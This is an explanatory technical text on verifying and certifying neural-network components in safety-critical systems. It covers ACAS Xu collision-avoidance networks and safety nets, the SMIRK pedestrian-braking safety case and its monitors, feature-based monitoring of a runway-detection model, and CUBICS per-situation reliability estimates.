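ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. Once a second, it chooses one of five advisories: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated a score for each advisory in a large grid of situations and stored the scores in a table. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the table takes up over 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers. Other researchers proposed replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together take up about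 3 MB.

The table gives engineers a reference specification, which they do not have for a pedestrian detector. They can look up the right advisory for any situation on the grid and compare it with the network's. The network's inputs are also easy to define because they are numbers, such as the distance to the intruder and the speeds of both aircraft, so engineers can write exact statements about the network's behaviour and try to prove them.

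*Reluplex* (2017) presented a program for such proofs and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. Each neuron in these networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a proof has to consider two cases per neuron. One network has six layers of 50 neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the program has to rule out most of them without trying each one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers used the program to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, and that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

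A typical property is that the network advises a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that such a proof covers a single run of the network. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a whole sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft responds to them. They searched for collisions by working backwards:

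1. They divided all possible near collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation left, into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier situations to a grid, ran the networks on them, and kept the ones in which the network would have given the advisory that led to the near collision.
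4. They repeated this until no earlier situation was left, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where encounters begin.

If no chain of situations leads from a near collision back to a starting point, the rounded version of the system is safe. If one does, the researchers replay it with the original networks to check whether the near collision also occurs without rounding.

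Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advisories at once, and an intruder that flies straight. Even so, they usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the near collision also occurred with the original networks. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near collision. The intruder's bearing had just passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values represent the same direction, but the change is a large jump in the network's input.

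Random simulation found far fewer of these failures. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 17 near collisions on average. When their vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so most campaigns of that size would have found none. In 150 million simulations with shrinking separation, no aircraft that had a near collision flew faster than 343 feet a second, while the backward search found a near collision with an aircraft flying at 964 feet a second. The simulations sampled speeds and angles evenly, so these counts cannot be used to estimate how often such failures would occur in service.

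The method also produced proofs of safety, but only for restricted speeds. One covers aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), which is faster than an airliner cruises. The other covers only an aircraft flying at 200 feet a second and an intruder at 185. Both proofs apply to the version that rounds its inputs, so designers relying on them would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. The near collisions may come from the table rather than the compression, because a network that reproduced the table perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes in it.

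### Safety nets for ACAS Xu

A safety net corrects the network's advisories wherever they differ from the table's. In 2021 Damour and colleagues divided a simplified version of the problem, with both speeds fixed, into 304,000 boxes, each a small range of distances and angles. A proof program checked whether every advisory the network could give within a box agreed with the table. The safety net stored the table's answers for the boxes where the program could not prove agreement. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and runs the network only if the situation is not there. A failed proof therefore takes up some memory but does not make the network unusable.

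Christensen and colleagues built safety nets in 2026 for two open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They compared the networks with the tables at every grid point:

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
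| Points stored in the safety net | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of networks and safety net | 5 MB | 234 MB |

Engineers can check every point, so they do not need a separate test set, and they want the networks to memorise the table. The generalisation bound EASA asks for is zero on the grid because it contains no new inputs.

But real encounters fall between grid points, and the system rounds them to the nearest one. The table for turns divides the full circle into 41 bearings about nine degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's bearing by about 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, this places the intruder almost 800 feet to the side of its true position, more than the 500 feet that define a near collision. The original tables reduced such errors by interpolating between points, and Damour and colleagues' boxes covered the space between points.

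The demonstration also does not show whether these systems need networks. They only have to return the best advisory at each grid point, and a plain list with one byte per point would take about 2 MB for turns and 36 MB for climbs and descents, less than the networks and safety nets take up now. Christensen and colleagues expect more compact storage to shrink the larger system to about 21 MB, but nine possible advisories fit into half a byte, which would shrink the plain list to 18 MB. Developers following Salay and Czarnecki's rule, which is to check first whether ordinary code could do the job, would favour the list. Compression may be more useful at full scale, where Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion points for one part of the ACAS Xu table.

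Conventional methods work well for this component because it has a specification. Engineers can test requirements point by point, and the fallback is an ordinary table lookup, but they needed new methods to prove properties of the networks and to search for collisions with the networks in the loop. Both kinds of safety net guarantee agreement with the table, so engineers still have to validate the table against the requirement that aircraft do not collide.

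### SMIRK's safety case

Without a table of correct outputs, SMIRK's developers split the requirement to brake for pedestrians, and only for pedestrians, into two parts. The learned component must identify pedestrians on a collision course and reject false detections of things that do not resemble its training data.

Borg and colleagues arranged SMIRK's checks in sequence. When the radar reports an object, the detector examines the latest camera image. If it finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image is unfamiliar. Ordinary rules then reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes only if the combined confidence is high enough.

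The extra checks matter because even a small error rate per image makes an error more likely over many images. The detector may report a false pedestrian in at most 0.1% of images, and an object on a collision course appears in 40 images during the last four seconds. If errors in these images were independent, the detector would mistake about 4% of non-pedestrian objects for pedestrians at least once.

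The developers also wrote roughly 20 data requirements and used a matrix to link them to the safety requirements. The images must show pedestrians from every angle, at distances of 10 to 100 metres and at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h. The box around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that fits.

Engineers can meet such requirements almost exactly in a simulator. Scripts ran 616 scenarios for each of the eight pedestrian figures, and the simulator supplied the labels, so no labeller had to interpret an instruction. The developers included much less variety in the non-pedestrian objects, using only five plain shapes, such as cubes and cones, in 100 scenarios. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that using a simulator particularly limits the validity of these negative examples. A detector that correctly ignores the shapes may still mistake a deer for a pedestrian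 and make the car brake.

Each data set contained different figures. The detector learned from three, its developers tested it on two more, and engineers from another company led the final verification on the remaining three: a businesswoman, a child and a road worker. The final test therefore shows whether the detector recognises new figures, which makes it a better test than one with new pictures of the same figures, though three are a very small sample of human appearance.

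### SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images

The second network is an autoencoder, which learns to compress each image to 1,024 numbers and then rebuild it. It rebuilds images like those in its training data fairly well and others less well, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the input is unfamiliar. SMIRK rejects an image if the average squared difference exceeds 0.004. The developers switched the check off for objects closer than 10 metres because its results there were highly unreliable.

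This monitor protects only against ghost braking. It runs after the detector has reported a pedestrian, and it can only stop the car from braking. It therefore can't correct the detector's misses, and it adds to them whenever it rejects a real pedestrian. If the detector misses 7% of pedestrians and the monitor wrongly rejects 2% of those detected, SMIRK misses 8.9% in total. The developers also decided that a rejected object stays rejected whatever later images show, so SMIRK will not brake for a child in unfamiliar clothes whom the monitor rejects before braking starts.

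The design is defensible because SMIRK only assists a driver, who can brake when SMIRK does not. A driverless car has no such fallback, so its makers would also need a monitor for missed pedestrians.

### Inspections and tests of SMIRK

Much of SMIRK's evidence comes from conventional methods. The developers held a hazard workshop, wrote unit tests for the ordinary code and formally inspected the requirements and the data specification. In the inspections, reviewers worked alone before comparing their findings, which let the developers estimate how much work remained. In the simplest version of this estimate, if two reviewers find a and b problems, of which m are the same, the total is about

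a × b / m

If one reviewer finds 20 items, the other finds 15, and ten of these are the same, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same items, much as a detector and its monitor can both fail in the dark.

Testing the detector required newer methods. The testers measured its performance on the whole verification set and on eight parts of it, including children, running pedestrians, and people partly outside the image. They counted a detection as correct if the predicted box matched the true one closely enough:

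area where the boxes overlap / total area the boxes cover ≥ 0.5

This measure can count a useful detection as an error. In one of the developers' examples, the detector drew a box around most of a pedestrian but scored only 0.3, so the test counted the box as a false positive. If the vehicle had been on a collision course, braking for that box would have been right. False positives in such a test therefore differ from ghost braking, which engineers can measure only with the whole system.

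For the whole system, the testers chose six properties of an encounter with a pedestrian, such as the car's speed and the angle at which the person crosses. These gave 2,430 combinations of values, and 25 scenarios were enough to cover every pair of values. Another 13 scenarios used objects that should not trigger the brakes. The testers then added a copy of each scenario with random changes of up to 10%. The simulator can determine whether the car would have hit the pedestrian without braking, so it serves as a test oracle, which is unavailable on a real road.

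These scenarios are better suited to finding faults than to estimating reliability. If SMIRK braked correctly in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and their 25 altered copies, and if all 50 were independent, the result would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%. Borg and colleagues reviewed the safety case in workshops and submitted it for peer review. They say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

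### Looking inside a landing system

In vision-based landing, a neural network finds the corners of the runway in a camera image, and ordinary geometry then uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. Errors of more than two pixels in locating the corners can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres, mostly along the flight path. Valentin and colleagues trained a research model for this task in 2026 and examined its internal features as possible evidence for certification.

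The researchers first had to close a specification gap. About 64% of the images came from airports with parallel runways, and more training could not have solved this problem because a picture cannot show which runway the pilot intends to use. They therefore painted a small coloured square in the corner of these images, red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre. They also narrowed the task by assuming that an earlier part of the system crops the image to the area around the runway.

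Conventional code can check part of the output. The four runway corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The two extra values let a program test whether the corners fit a runway of the known size. This check cannot detect wrong corners that fit the runway as seen from a different position.

Valentin and colleagues wanted to know whether the network relies on the runway or on incidental features such as haze or the colours of a particular simulator. Their network divides the image into 256 patches and represents each patch by a list z of 384 numbers. They looked for 512 recurring patterns, d₁ to d₅₁₂, from which they could approximately rebuild every list:

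z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

Each patch can have at most eight nonzero weights x, which encourages each pattern to stand for something recognisable. The patterns that appeared together accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the lists.

The images came from four sources: a flight simulator and three collections of satellite or aerial views. A pattern that appears about equally often in all four probably represents something they share, such as the edge of a runway. The researchers called these patterns content. A pattern concentrated in one or two sources more likely represents the look of those images, which they called style. They divided the standard deviation of each pattern's four frequencies by the mean. Frequencies of 9%, 10%, 10% and 11% give 0.07, while 1%, 1%, 2% and 20% give 1.35. They classified the half of the patterns with the lower values as content.

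Content patterns accounted for 82% of the network's reliance. Image patches where some of these patterns were strongest showed runway markings, edges and the horizon, which a reviewer can inspect directly, unlike a table of weights. However, a second network that had started training from random values scored 80%, although its average error was 7.4 pixels compared with 4.4 for the first. The score therefore cannot be used to tell a more accurate network from a less accurate one. The dividing line also guarantees that half the patterns count as content, and if all four sources show only clear skies, a pattern for clear skies may be counted as content too.

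### A monitor that reads the network's features

Under EASA's guidance, developers should monitor a system's internal representation of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs. Valentin and colleagues built such a monitor from the patterns. Its default is that the network has not found a runway, and each relevant pattern present can only raise the estimated probability that it has. If the probability stays too low, the system discards the position estimate.

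The monitor needed only 34 of the 512 patterns, and 78% of those counted as content. Given one image with a runway and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the right image about 96% of the time. The share of failures it would catch is a separate figure that depends on where engineers set the alarm threshold and how many false alarms they accept.

The images without a runway came from the same pictures, cropped so that all four corners were outside the frame. The experiment therefore tested whether the monitor detects a missing runway, which is easier than detecting that the network has placed a corner five pixels too far to the left. A misplaced corner may be more dangerous because the result looks plausible. Half the test images had an average error above 1.9 pixels, close to the size at which position errors can become serious.

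The monitor also depends on the same internal features as the network it checks. If a straight road produces the same patterns as a runway, the network may mistake it for one and the monitor may miss the error. This raises s, the share of the network's failures that the monitor also misses. The geometric check and a separate navigation sensor could catch some of these cases, and Valentin and colleagues present their monitor as an addition to such checks. They tested it on stored images, and still need to find out whether the patterns remain stable when they retrain the network.

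### Reliability in the current situation

A monitor checks one input at a time, but engineers also need to know whether a component is reliable enough to use at all in the current conditions. They can use CUBICS, the 2026 method that estimates a separate failure rate for each situation, to find out. Herd and colleagues applied it to a network that detects people and vehicles in 10,000 driving images.

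| Situation | People in the images | People detected |
|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

Leaving those 22 people out raises the overall figure by only 0.04 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice the problem with fog from that figure. If the 22 count as independent tests, the true detection rate in fog at dawn or dusk is between about 8% and 45%. Even the upper end is far below 65%, so the weakness is probably real, although several of the people may appear in the same few images.

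With so little data, the estimate also depends on what engineers assumed beforehand. If r is the number of people detected and m the number missed, CUBICS estimates the detection rate as

(r + 2a) / (r + m + 2)

where a is the rate assumed before any tests. With a = 0.5, five detections and 17 misses give 25%. An assumption of 10% or 90% changes this to 22% or 28%. The images contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The formula still gives a detection rate of 33%, which comes entirely from the assumption. CUBICS therefore reports an uncertainty alongside each estimate, 0.67 for the truck and 0.08 for people in fog at dawn or dusk, on a scale where 1 means no evidence.

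A car's assessment of its situation can also be uncertain. If the car estimates an 80% probability of rain, CUBICS counts a missed pedestrian as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. Systematic mistakes are harder to handle. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned results from clear days to fog, the estimate for fog improved although the detector had not. A dirty sensor that fails to detect fog could cause the same error on the road.

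A carmaker could use these estimates to slow the car, hand control to the driver or keep the system switched off in fog until engineers have collected more data. The detection rates alone do not show how urgent these measures are, because the method counts a distant, half-hidden person the same as someone directly in front of the car. Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS on simulated failures and stored images, and have not yet used it to control a vehicle.
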